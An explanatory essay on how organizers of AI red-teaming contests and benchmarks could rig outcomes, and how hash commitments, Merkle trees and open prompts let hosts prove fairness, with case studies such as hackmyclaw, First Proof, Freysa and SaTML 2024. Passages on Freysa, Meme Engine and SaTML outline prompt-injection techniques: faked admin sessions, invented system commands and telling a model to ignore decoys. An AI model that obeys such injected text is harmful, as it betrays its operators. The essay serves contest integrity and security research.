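# Proving that AI competitions are not rigged by their organizers

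## Hosts, contestants and the ways a contest can be rigged

AI competitions are public contests in which people try to break an AI system, or AI systems attempt the same set of tasks, under rules set by an organizer. The results have financial consequences. AI labs promote new models with their coding scores, and companies use those scores to decide which tools to buy, as Ganhotra observes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). The organizer, or host, nearly always knows something the contestants don't, such as the secret they are trying to find or the answers to the test. The contest depends on this hidden knowledge, but it also lets the host rig the outcome in ways that outsiders cannot see.

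Suppose a company puts a secret phrase in its chatbot's instructions and offers $10,000 to the first person who can make the chatbot reveal it. Thousands of people try for a month, nobody collects the prize, and the company advertises the result as evidence that its product is secure. The product may be secure, or the company may have left the phrase out of the instructions, put a filter in front of the chatbot in the second week, or ignored a correct answer. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, because in every case they see only a long list of failed attempts and an unclaimed prize.

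A real contest in February 2026 came close to this. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes giving an AI assistant an email address and inviting readers of a technology forum to make it leak the contents of a file. In three days 1,600 senders wrote 4,000 emails, and none of them got the secret. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that by June there had been 6,000 attempts, still without a winner. The assistant did not normally answer its mail. The contest's website, hackmyclaw (2026), had a public log that showed senders and times but not the content of the emails. The prize was to go to the first person who sent Irarrázaval the contents of the file, so only he could say whether anybody had won. Nothing suggests that he cheated. He published the security rules he had given the assistant,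 and he was an individual who was not testing a product of his own. But contestants could not tell his contest from a dishonest one with an identical website.

### Kinds of contest and the parties to them

In a red-teaming challenge, contestants try to make an AI system break its developer's rules. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported in October on a challenge with $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in a place such as a web page, hoping that an AI agent will read and obey them during a task.

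In a capture-the-flag game, the goal is to obtain one secret string, the flag, and a contestant proves success by producing it. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, used this format in 2026 with seven challenges and more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026). Extracting data from one of the simulated apps took 58 techniques and about an hour in English, but only one simple question in Khmer.

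In a benchmark contest, the contestants are AI systems scored on the same tasks. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) scored eleven commercial systems on 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and databases, and kept the tasks sealed. The systems' makers had not entered them and were not notified before the runs. This is fairly common in benchmarking, and it means that makers may have no chance to object to the rules.

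Besides the host and the contestants, a contest usually has a sponsor, who pays for it; a platform, which supplies the software that contestants play through and keeps the records; and a judge, who decides whether an attempt counts. Sometimes different organizations fill these roles. A prize-winner's account from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes one such contest, held in 2024 at the DEF CON hacking convention. A volunteer group called the AI Village hosted it, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had made the model, the company Dreadnode provided one of the two submission systems, and a panel judged the entries. Irarrázaval hosted his contest, judged it and ran the platform. He also put up $100 of the eventual $1,000 prize, and outside sponsors paid the rest. Concentrating the roles like this is cheap and quick, but it also means the host could rig the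 contest without anyone else's cooperation or silence.

### What hosts stand to gain

A vendor's interest in the outcome of a contest it hosts depends on what it sells. A vendor that invites attacks on its own product wants the product to withstand them. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge llmail inject* (2025) describes a $10,000 contest in which teams had to get past several defences, including Microsoft's own, and every unsolved level was good publicity for the defence used in it. A firm that sells protection for other people's systems may profit from the opposite result, since each successful attack gives customers a reason to buy protection. Mitchell's *CrowdStrike launches AI security challenge with AWS* (2026) reports that in August the security company CrowdStrike launched a $100,000 contest on attacks against AI agents.

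An organizer who charges for each attempt earns more when people keep trying, and so does best when the prize always seems just out of reach. In Freysa, a 2024 game of this type, one message cost $444.36 by the time somebody won, according to Willison in *0xfreysa/agent*. A sponsor with a competing model wants a high score, and seeing the questions early would help it get one. Mathematicians objected for this reason when they learned that OpenAI had funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts.

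Platforms want to keep their paying customers. Gray Swan, the host of the $300,000 challenge, also helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release, and two of those three are among the prize's sponsors. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses "evaluator capture" for the risk that an evaluator's dependence on such revenue makes its findings less valuable to everyone else. The size of the effect is unclear. The paper's test with language models playing the roles consisted of two paired simulations, and the results did not match the hypothesised shift in market share.

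Gray Swan's record gives some reassurance that pressure from its customers would not guarantee them flattering results. An earlier competition on its platform produced at least one successful attack against each of 13 leading models. The company published a paper on the data with several of the labs and two government institutes, one of which, CAISI, summarised it in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

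The host and the contestant are often the same company. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, and found that the developers had run 68% of the evaluations internally.

### Routes to a rigged result

A host that wants a particular result can act at any point from the design of the contest to the payment of the prize. In order of time, the routes are these:

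1. The host sets an impossible task, for instance by offering a prize for a secret that the chatbot does not hold.
2. The host chooses the secret after seeing play, so that any correct guess becomes a wrong one.
3. The host alters or swaps the system during play, putting a stronger one in place of one that contestants are close to breaking.
4. The host leaks the secret, the questions or the answers to a favoured contestant.
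5. The host chooses which questions, entries or scores to show, and drops the ones it dislikes.
6. The host judges by a movable standard, accepting from one contestant what it rejects from another.
7. The host refuses to pay, whether by ignoring a winning claim or by discovering a breach of the rules afterwards.

A contest can be rigged without any false numbers if only some of the results are shown. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that one company tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, before it made a single model public.

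Rigging is hard to detect because honest hosts do things that look much like the items on this list. Irarrázaval restarted his assistant several times during the contest because, after a few hundred attacks, it had begun to skip emails as probable injection attempts. At DEF CON, the organizers added a harder tier on the second day and began to require entries in English, since the judges had struggled to grade Japanese and Korean. One contestant, who later wrote the CSET account, had won a first bounty with an attack that used both languages, and won the grand prize after talking with the organizers about what they were looking for. A disappointed rival could describe all this as changing the standard and giving inside help, though the CSET account suggests that the organizers were still learning how to run a new kind of contest.

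Language models make rigging harder to detect, because the same prompt can produce different replies. IMDA saw an app protect its data in one instance and release it in another. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025), which studied a ten-day game that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran together, cautions that even the solution a designer intended may not work every time. So a prompt that works one day and fails the next is poor evidence that someone swapped the model, and a host who did swap it can blame the randomness. A task that nobody solves may also just be hard. In the HackerOne and Hack The Box game, about 98% of active players solved the introductory task and about 34% solved the last.

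The totals don't show whether the contest was rigged either. If the secret was within the assistant's reach, and if each email was an independent attempt with the same chance of success, then 6,000 failures would put that chance below about 1 in 2,000, with 95% confidence. No contestant could check the first assumption, and the second was false. Around email 500 the assistant wrote in its memory that it was probably the target of a coordinated security exercise, which may well have made it warier of later messages. A run of 6,000 failures against one strong model is quite believable without any rigging, since the competition in which contestants broke all 13 models took more than 250,000 attempts, an average of roughly 19,000 per model.

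### Why hosts keep secrets at all

Publishing everything about a benchmark to guard against rigging would destroy the test, because developers train their models on enormous quantities of internet text, and the published questions end up in it. A model trained on the questions can score well from memory. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites audits that found over 45% overlap between question-answering benchmarks and training text, and in which OpenAI's GPT-4 could supply hidden answers from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, in 57% of cases. Ganhotra connects such contamination, among other faults, with SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 and retired in February 2026.

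Publishing a flag ends a game even faster, since everybody who reads it can claim the prize. The rules of hackmyclaw therefore barred players from sharing the secret before the contest ended. A host can disclose much else, including the model, the scoring rules and sometimes the system prompt (the instructions an operator gives a model before the user's messages), but must keep at least one thing hidden during play.

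Wohnig and colleagues point out that a private benchmark shifts authority to its curator, who alone controls access, updates and scoring. Secrecy therefore protects the contest against cheating by contestants but leaves it exposed to cheating by the host. Stenstrom and colleagues openly acknowledge this problem in their own work. They call a private set of tasks "unfalsifiable by the reader" and do not regard their safeguards as a sufficient answer.

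### Motive, act and proof

Three employees of Iterate.ai wrote *IB²*. The company sells AI systems to businesses and competes with some of the companies whose products they scored. This gives them a conflict of interest, which is a motive to prefer one result over another, whether or not anybody acts on it. Manipulation means doing one of the seven things listed above in order to change the result. *IB²* discloses the conflict and leaves Iterate's own systems out of the ranking, but concedes that this does not solve the problem, since the three had developed the tasks against those systems. None of this is evidence that they manipulated a score.

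Critics and defenders of evaluators both tend to confuse having a conflict of interest with acting on it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the conflict-of-interest rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators. Under these rules, evaluators report whether staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer, so an assessment of Anthropic could record "No" while one of the evaluators was discussing a job there. This is a real gap, which medical journals closed long ago by asking about recent ties as well as current ones. But the example doesn't show that the evaluator softened a finding, so the paper's charge that such evaluations are "clearly captured" is stronger than the example supports.

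An evaluator who acts in good faith can also be biased, which *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) describes as a risk of private evaluation.

A host's motive to rig a contest and its means of doing so call for different remedies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends disclosure and recusal for financial conflicts, and would have companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. These measures weaken the motive but leave the host able to manipulate the contest. Evidence of such manipulation is usually thin. Even *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which is very critical of the industry, grants that widespread intentional misconduct is "hard, if not impossible, to prove". Many accusations have therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted.

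An honest host has the reverse problem of proving that it did not cheat. It can let contestants check a claim themselves during play, for example by publishing the system's code so that they can run their own copy. It can let them check later by publishing a commitment beforehand, which is a short value that fixes a secret without revealing it. Otherwise, contestants must trust a named third party who has seen what they are not allowed to see.

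*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) applies the idea of checking later to judging. It notes that an operator can claim to have hidden the contestants' names from the judges, but nobody else can verify this. It proposes that each AI judge lock in its score before learning which model wrote the answer. In a pilot of 58 questions, some judges changed their scores after learning the name, but most pairings of judge and model showed no significant shift, so the pilot is weak evidence of bias. The case for locking scores does not depend on the pilot, because a locked score shows that the judge did not revise it after the official unveiling. However, a judge that had recognised a model by its style, or received the name privately, could still lock in a biased score.

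Gray Swan's earlier competition is an example of relying on a third party. CAISI, a US government centre for AI testing, contributed to the method of analysis and arranged to receive competition data, including contestants' attack strategies. Outsiders who cannot inspect all of that data have to trust CAISI, but a false account of the competition would succeed only if CAISI went along with it or missed it.

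Each kind of proof covers a particular claim, not the whole contest. If Irarrázaval had published a commitment to the contents of his file before the first email arrived, and opened it at the end, contestants could have confirmed that the secret existed all along. They would still have had to take his word that the assistant could read the file.

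## Committing to secrets before play begins

Irarrázaval could have published a one-line commitment. To make it, he would have needed a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a very common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same output, but a tiny change to the input gives an unrelated output. For instance, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A computer takes about a millionth of a second to calculate a hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, or to recover an input from its hash except by guessing.

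### How a host commits to a secret

Call the secret m and the hash function H. The procedure has five steps:

1. The host draws a long random number r, the salt, and tells nobody.
2. The host computes c = H(r, m), the hash of the salt followed by the secret, and publishes c before play begins.
3. The host runs the contest.
4. The host publishes r and m. Cryptographers call this opening the commitment.
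5. Anybody who wishes computes H(r, m) and checks that the result equals c.

If the result differs from c, the host has changed something. This blocks the second way of rigging the competition, in which the host picks the secret after seeing contestants' guesses.

The scheme needs two properties, hiding and binding. Hiding means that c reveals nothing useful about m. More exactly, if a contestant names two possible secrets and the host tosses a coin to decide which to commit to, no feasible amount of computing lets the contestant pick the right one noticeably more than half the time. Binding means that the host cannot find two pairs, (r, m) and (r′, m′), with different secrets but the same hash, so it cannot open c in two ways. For SHA-256, the best known general attack takes about 2^128 hashes, which would take roughly ten trillion years on a machine that computed a billion billion hashes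 a second.

A host can lose the binding property through carelessness or avoid it on purpose. In 2004, researchers found two inputs with the same MD5 hash, so a host that used this older function today could prepare two files with the same hash and decide later which to show. A host can also take advantage of an unspecified salt length. If it hashes the digits 58317204, it can say afterwards that the salt was 5831 and the flag 7204, or that the salt was 58317 and the flag 204. Announcing the salt's length in advance prevents this. The host must also publish c somewhere it cannot quietly edit. A line on its own website is weak evidence unless other people copied it before play began.

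### Why short secrets need a salt

Suppose the flag is a six-digit number and the host publishes its hash without a salt. A contestant with a laptop can hash all million candidates in about a second and see which one matches, so the host has in effect published the flag. With a secret 256-bit salt, the contestant would also have to guess the salt, which has about 10^77 possible values.

The salt has to stay secret for this to work. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) explains that websites that store passwords use salts differently, keeping each user's salt beside the hash. The salt stops a thief from using a ready-made table of hashed passwords, but a thief who has both the salt and the hash can still guess one password at a time. A six-digit flag with a public salt could be guessed as quickly as one with no salt.

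But a secret salt prevents a contestant who finds the flag from checking it against c until the host opens the commitment. If the flag is itself a long random string, say 32 random characters, the host can leave out the salt, because nobody could guess such a flag. The winner can then prove the win to anyone by showing the flag, so people would notice if the host ignored a correct answer.

### Committing to many answers at once

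The host of a benchmark with a thousand answers may want to open only a few, for instance when a developer disputes a question or the host retires part of the test. The simplest method is a hash list. The host commits to each answer separately, using a different salt for each, and publishes a single hash of the list of commitments. To open one answer, the host releases the list, the answer and that answer's salt.

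A Merkle tree does the same with less data. Take eight answers with commitments c1 to c8. The host hashes them in pairs to get four values, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the two to get the root, which is all it publishes. To open answer 3, it releases that answer, its salt and three other hashes: c4, the hash of c1 and c2, and the hash that covers c5 to c8. A reader can then recompute the root and check that it matches the published one. Opening one of a thousand answers would take ten such hashes instead of three. A list of a thousand hashes takes up only 32 kilobytes, though, so most contests could publish the list instead.

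Either way, each answer needs its own salt. Opening answer 3 exposes c4, so if answer 4 has the same salt and only four possible choices, anyone can find answer 4 in at most four guesses.

### The first batch of First Proof

A group of mathematicians tried something close to this in February 2026. One of them, Daniel Spielman of Yale, had complained that almost all papers about language models doing mathematics came from the companies that made the models. "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement," he says in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*.

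On 5 February, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions that had come up in its authors' own research. Each question's author had an unpublished proof of about five pages or less. The group posted the proofs in encrypted form the same day and released them on 13 February, as promised. In the meantime, anybody could try the questions on any AI system.

The eleven authors stated that they had received no funding for designing or running the project, and that none of them had worked for or advised an AI company during it or would do so while contributing. This removes the most obvious motive for favouring a company, but a mathematician might still prefer the machines to fail. A host with that preference could have posed questions that nobody could answer, which the human proofs ruled out once they were released.

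Over several weeks, the group tested about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI, partly to find the limit of what the models could solve. The group turned off the setting that allows training on users' chats, but Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30. The companies therefore had many of the questions, though not the answers, before the public did. Nothing suggests that either company used them.

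In the group's own final tests, on 4 and 5 February, the best public models gave correct proofs for the ninth and tenth questions. Scientific American reported in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that a nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. Tamara Kolda, who set the tenth, judged the best AI answer better than her own. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, she recounts that two AI answers were so alike that she suspected a common source, and that she found the technique in a published paper neither had cited.

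Martin Hairer, who wrote the first question, had once posted a short sketch of the proof on his homepage, and ChatGPT cited the sketch as though it were a complete proof. So the group had been wrong to state that none of the answers had ever appeared on the internet. Encryption could not have revealed this, because an encrypted file looks the same whether or not its contents are also available elsewhere.

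Outside teams reported more solutions. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos listed questions 3 and 10 as solved by AI, pending an audit. Aletheia, an AI system from Google DeepMind, produced two attempts at question 7. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) classes one as valid and the other as invalid. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and at first thought six of its proofs were probably right. It then withdrew its proof of question 2, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists its proofs of questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 as likely to be correct. Together these reported solutions cover seven of the ten questions, but some were checked much more thoroughly than others.

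People then argued about how much of this the machines had done alone. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, asked the model to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some questions. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired", according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* adds that the researchers had not kept clear records of the transcripts. They later found a prompting method that they said needed no human help, but at the time of the report they had tested it on only one proof.

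The original paper by Abouzaid and colleagues did not ban human mathematical input or set out a grading scheme. They wanted to know what AI could do without an expert in the loop, but they invited people to "experiment" with the questions and asked for complete transcripts as an ideal. Scientific American went further than that paper supports when it wrote that the rules forbade such input, as did the editor who introduced Kolda's essay and called OpenAI's help "strictly against the rules of the project". OpenAI disclosed the help, but how much it contributed to the five proofs is unsettled, and without full transcripts outsiders have little evidence to judge by. An account from the Harvard Mathematics Department describes the same difficulty with other entries, and the organizers decided to run the models themselves in a second batch.

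### Why an encrypted answer may not be a commitment

Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that the solutions they released were identical to the ones they had encrypted. Whether outsiders could verify this depends on the cipher, which their paper's account of the procedure does not name. In July 2026 a group based mainly at the Technion in Israel ran a similar contest, with eight formulas its members had proved and two conjectures they had not. They also kept their proofs encrypted at first, and *The Ramanujan Challenge For AI* (2026) does not name the cipher either.

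People design ciphers to hide messages from outsiders, and a cipher can do that perfectly without preventing the key holder from later claiming the message was different. The one-time pad is a clear example. Suppose the flag is 4071 and the key is 2580. The host adds them digit by digit, dropping any tens, and publishes the result, 6551. Nobody without the key can learn anything about the flag from that number. But if a contestant guesses 4071, the host can claim that the key was 7662, which decrypts 6551 to 9999. The host can find a key that produces any four-digit flag.

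Modern ciphers use short keys, so the host cannot choose any message it likes after publishing the encrypted file, but some ciphers let it prepare two answers in advance. With AES-GCM, which protects a large share of internet traffic, a dishonest host can pick two keys, build one encrypted file that decrypts without error to a different answer under each, and later release whichever key suits it. Publishing a hash of the encrypted file does not prevent this, because the file never changes. The host should instead publish a salted hash of the answer, or publish the encrypted file together with a hash of the key.

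The gap probably made little difference in First Proof. A mathematical proof is right or wrong no matter who posts it, and experts could examine the released versions, so the host would have gained very little by swapping one answer for another. In a contest where the answer is an arbitrary password, the same gap would let the host cheat every contestant.

### Answers that contestants can check themselves

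Contestants cannot use an encrypted answer until the host releases the key. Bricman's hashmarks, proposed in 2023, were meant to let developers check their answers immediately, without the host. He was concerned with tests of dangerous knowledge, such as bioterrorism, where publishing the correct answers would do harm.

In his scheme, several experts write questions and hash the answers, using the text of each question as the salt. An organizer, the auditor, passes each expert's questions to the others, who answer them and hash their answers in the same way. The auditor then discards any question that too few experts answered or for which the hashes differ, and publishes the rest with the questions in plain text and the answers hashed. To check a model's answer, a developer hashes it and looks for a match. The auditor never sees the answers, so it cannot leak them. Agreement between experts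 is also some evidence that an answer is correct, which an ordinary commitment does not provide, though the experts may all have made the same mistake.

The scheme works only for answers with one exact form, such as the standard name of a chemical, because a different spelling gives a different hash. The answers also have to be hard to guess, because the salt is public. Bricman slows down guessing with a slow hash, a function designed to use a lot of time and memory. His example settings allow about one guess per minute on one core of an ordinary processor. At that rate, trying every six-digit number would take nearly two years on one core, but less than 17 hours on a thousand.

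Attackers seldom need to try every possible answer. If the answer is one of 10,000 common chemicals, one processor core can find it within a week. Bricman points out that a language model can also rank the candidates by likelihood, and if the right answer is among the first hundred, the search takes under two hours. As models get better at guessing, the hash protects the answer less. A host that marked answers privately could limit each contestant to one attempt, but nobody can limit attempts on a published hash, and a developer who reports a match need not disclose how many guesses it took.

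### What a commitment leaves open

The check in step 5 gives the same result whether the answer is right or wrong. For example, the Ramanujan contest's list of proved formulas includes one for √10005/π, but the statement of the problem ends with the words "we conjecture that". This was most likely a wording slip, since the organizers later counted all eight formulas as proved. But while the proofs remained encrypted, contestants could not tell whether the file contained a proof of that formula, an unfinished argument or a blank page.

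A commitment also doesn't establish that the task is solvable. The proofs released in First Proof showed that a specialist could answer each question. With a committed flag, as with Irarrázaval's file, contestants must trust that the chatbot can read the flag and that the chatbot is the one the host described.

A host can also make several commitments and open only the convenient one. For a yes-or-no answer, two commitments posted under different names are enough. The rules can prevent this by naming, before play, the one place where the commitment will appear and the exact number of values it will contain, so that a second commitment elsewhere does not count. Hosts that make random draws can cheat in a similar way.

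A host may also refuse to open its commitment, perhaps by claiming to have lost the salt, which contestants cannot recover. The rules can treat a missing opening as a loss for the host, preferably with someone else already holding the prize, and technical methods exist for releasing a secret at a fixed time. First Proof relied on a date announced in advance and on the reputations of eleven named academics, which was reasonable for an experiment without prize money but would be a weak guarantee from a company with $100,000 to lose.

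Finally, the host may have shared m with a favoured contestant. This does not change c, so the opening will still verify.

### Judges who commit to their scores

The locked scores that Pardasani and Singh proposed in August 2026 are commitments of the same kind. The AI judge draws a secret salt and sends the hash of its score and the salt to a blockchain, a shared record that is meant to be very hard to alter. After the system reveals which model wrote the answer, the judge submits the score and the salt, and a program on the blockchain recomputes the hash and records the score if it matches. Without the salt, anybody could guess the score from its hash, because there are so few possible scores.

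Pardasani and Singh demonstrated the software on Anvil, a blockchain that programmers run on their own computers for testing. The demonstration shows that the steps work in the right order, but it would not convince a sceptical contestant, because whoever runs a private test chain can restart it and rewrite the entries.

In the pilot, seven models scored answers written by three models, first without the author's name and then with it. No model scored its own answers, which left 18 pairings of judge and author. Half of the 58 questions were factual, and the other half concerned politics or preferences. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, scores shifted significantly in two pairings on the political and preference questions and in one pairing on the factual questions. Chance alone would produce nearly two such results in 36 tests on average, and none of the three would remain significant after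 the standard correction for multiple tests.

Pardasani and Singh emphasize effects in smaller groups of questions. On questions about the trade conflict over computer chips, the judge GLM 5.1 scored the Indian model Sarvam M higher by 7 points when the name was shown. On political questions, Llama 3.3 scored OpenAI's GPT OSS higher by 1.56 points. That result has a p-value of 0.0033 but is based on only nine answers. Pardasani and Singh examined these small groups first and merged some of them later, which makes a chance finding more likely. The direction of the effects is also unclear. Their formula subtracts the score with the name from the score without it, so a positive gap should mean that the score fell when the name was shown, yet they describe positive gaps as increases. They call the study a pilot and say that the marginal results need to be replicated on a larger scale.

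### Commitments by contestants

Contestants sometimes need protection from the host as well. Someone who finds a way to break a chatbot usually has to show the attack to the host before being paid. The host can then claim that it already knew of the attack, or that someone else reported it first, and fix the weakness without paying.

A contestant can prepare for a dispute with the host over who found an attack first by writing down the attack, adding their name and a salt, and posting the hash in public before contacting the host. If the dispute arises, the contestant opens the commitment by revealing the text and salt. The name has to be inside the hash because otherwise a rival could copy the hash onto their own page the same day, wait for the opening, and claim to have had the attack all along. The commitment proves that the contestant had written the attack down by the time the hash was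 posted, but not that the attack worked or that the host received it. Opening it in public could put users at risk if the weakness is still there, so it may be better to open it only to an arbitrator.

The host can also commit to the attacks it already knows about by publishing the root of a Merkle tree of them before the contest. When it rejects an entry as a duplicate, it reveals the matching attack with a proof that it is in the tree. The contestant can then verify the claim without learning the other attacks.

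Hashes can also show whether a contestant finished before the answers came out. OpenAI published its First Proof attempts at 12:00 a.m. Pacific time on 14 February, about when the official answers came out. A contestant that publishes this late can rule out copying by posting a hash of its proofs a day earlier. OpenAI's proof for question 2 was mistaken, which is some evidence that it did not copy the official answer to that question.

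The Ramanujan contest kept a public record of this sort for its contestants. The organizers asked people not to post full solutions before 1 August, but promised that credit for proving an open conjecture would follow the order of submission. For each entry made through the contest's website, Ramanujan Machine (2026) therefore listed the contestant's name, a SHA-256 hash and the time. The order could well have mattered, because *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the two conjectures received a correct formal proof, meaning one a computer can check line by line, and several others that are probably correct.

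The organizers received the files and recorded the submission times, so the list works more like a receipt than a commitment hidden from the host. A contestant who saved a copy of the page and kept the file can show what they sent and when. The list also makes it harder for a contestant to submit many versions and mention only the best. One person appears on it more than 20 times, and Sorani and colleagues set aside 39 of the contest's 228 submissions as older versions of later ones. The last line records an entry at 00:01:49 on 2 August, nearly three minutes after the deadline, so rivals can ask whether the organizers counted it.

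## Hidden system prompts in prompt-injection games

A commitment to a flag fixes only a short string. In many AI contests, that string sits inside a much longer system prompt, and the wording of the rest of the prompt largely determines how hard the flag is to extract. These contests test prompt injection, an attack in which someone writes text that a language model treats as instructions from its operator. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) explains that the attack works when a system fails to keep its trusted instructions strictly separate from the untrusted text it reads.

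If the system prompt is hidden, the host can rig the game in seconds and leave no trace that players can see. It can add a line to block a trick that nearly worked, give a friend an easier prompt than everyone else, or leave the flag out altogether.

Many prompts also contain decoys, false flags meant to mislead attackers. A dishonest host could therefore tell a player who had extracted the real flag that it was a decoy. A commitment to the flag would expose that lie, but it would not reveal edits to the rest of the prompt.

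### Freysa

Freysa, a game that began on 22 November 2024, did not hide its prompt. Players sent messages to a chatbot that controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and was told never to pay it out. The first player to make it pay would win the pot. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10, the price rose by 0.78% with each message up to $4,500, and 70% of the fees went into the pot. After 195 players had made 482 attempts, one of them won $47,316.05. The winning message was written to look like a session with administrator's rights, misdescribed the chatbot's payment function, and offered a donation.

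Willison wrote that he was "pretty skeptical" of challenges based on a hidden prompt, but he made an exception for Freysa because anyone could inspect the prompt and the source code. He did not give his reasons for the skepticism, but the fact that a host can edit a hidden prompt is reason enough. Freysa's players could see that the chatbot had a function for paying out the prize and that written instructions were the main obstacle. They could also test attacks cheaply on their own copy instead of paying hundreds of dollars a message. The host could publish the whole prompt because the goal was to trigger an action, whereas a host whose players try to extract a flag has to hide at least the flag.

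The Decoder reported that the game's smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules, was public too. This let outsiders check claims about the money. The Decoder wrote that 30% of the fees went to the developer, but Bitcoinist quotes an observer who saw in a transaction that half of that 30% went into a token for the players. The Decoder also gave the average price of a message as $418.93, but by the published formula the average was about $110 and the last message cost about $420.

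### What Freysa's players could not check

Players did not know for certain which model answered them. Card, who analysed the game on a personal website, writes that it used GPT-4 but could not determine the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. According to SourcePulse's *agent*, a summary of the game's code, the developers did not specify the exact model or configuration. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4, and some were probably easier to trick than others.

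The exact wording of the prompt is also uncertain. The Block quotes the line "If you decide to send the money, then you will fail", while Starlog's *Freysa*, another summary of the code, has a line that starts "If your decision is set to". One may be an earlier draft, and the difference probably did not affect anyone's chances. Still, a host can publish one prompt and run another, and players cannot tell from the outside.

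The largest gap was the server that passed each message to the model and reported the model's decision to the smart contract. It had to run outside the blockchain because a smart contract cannot run a language model. Whoever controlled the server could have discarded a winning reply, added lines to the prompt, or released the money to a friend without any decision from the model. Players could read the public code to see what the server was supposed to do, but they had to trust that it did so.

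Card mentions in a footnote that at least one person online had called the game a scam because of problems on the blockchain side. The footnote gives no details, and the suspicion remains unresolved. In *Strange AI flirting contest with thousands of dollars in prizes*, Anh Vũ described the developers as anonymous, so players knew little about the people they were trusting. The payment is on public record, but the record shows only that the money reached an address, which could in principle belong to a friend of the host. That is less likely because, according to Bitcoinist, the winner was already known for solving puzzles of this kind.

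### The later acts

In the second game, Act II, the developers kept the same aim and cut the maximum price of a message to $20. In Act III, players instead had to get the chatbot to say "I love you" in a five-message conversation, and the prompt, hidden at first, was gradually made public over seven days. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports that the winner collected $20,843.04. It also includes an explanation the developers relayed in Freysa's name, that without a private directive, "our interactions lose their meaning".

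A first-day player in Act III could not be sure that the system prompt revealed on the seventh day was the one they had played against. A commitment to the prompt, published on the first day, would at least have shown that the host wrote it before play began, but The Block's article does not mention one.

Two further games, Meme Engine and Encyclopedia Galactica, opened with their full directives and scoring methods secret, to be revealed later. Alea Research reports that the winner of Meme Engine took $15,632 by typing a nonsense phrase as though it were a system command, which triggered a test framework. If the developers had left a test feature in the game, anyone they told about it would have had a large advantage, whereas in an open game every player could have found it in the code. There may also have been no such feature, and the model may have responded as if an invented command were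 real. Nothing suggests that the winner had inside help.

### SaTML 2024

In a competition at SaTML, an academic conference on secure machine learning, the teams, not the host, wrote the prompts. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams first wrote defences for a chatbot that held a secret, then attacked other teams' defences. The host ran the platform and chose the two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2.

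A defence consisted of a prompt of up to 512 characters and two optional filters on the chatbot's replies, one a short program and the other a language model. The platform inserted the secret, six random letters and digits, in a sentence directly before the team's prompt, so every chatbot had something to reveal. The host also tested each defence on ordinary questions, so that nobody could win with a chatbot that refused everything. Teams submitted 72 defences, of which 44 passed.

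Attackers could practise as much as they liked on each defence, with random secrets. For the scored attempts, the secret stayed fixed, each team had ten guesses, and each chat took 50 points off a maximum of 1,050. The rules required the same model and defence for practice and scored attempts. This gave teams a rough check on the host, because they would have had grounds to complain if an attack that nearly always worked in practice kept failing in scored attempts.

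163 teams registered, and the attackers held 137,063 chats, about 4% of which ended in a correct guess. Attackers broke each of the 44 defences at least once. The three winning defences all used decoys, which attackers overcame by extracting the false flags first and then telling the model to ignore them.

The host had no defence of its own to protect, and the prize money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. A team scored nothing for breaking its own defence, though two friendly teams could still have helped each other. The host held the secrets and decided whether guesses were correct, and the published rules do not mention a commitment. But it later released the prompts, filters, secrets, guesses and chats, including the text before and after each filter. Large-scale falsification would have been risky because the 65 teams that had made attacks could compare the release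 with what they remembered or had saved.

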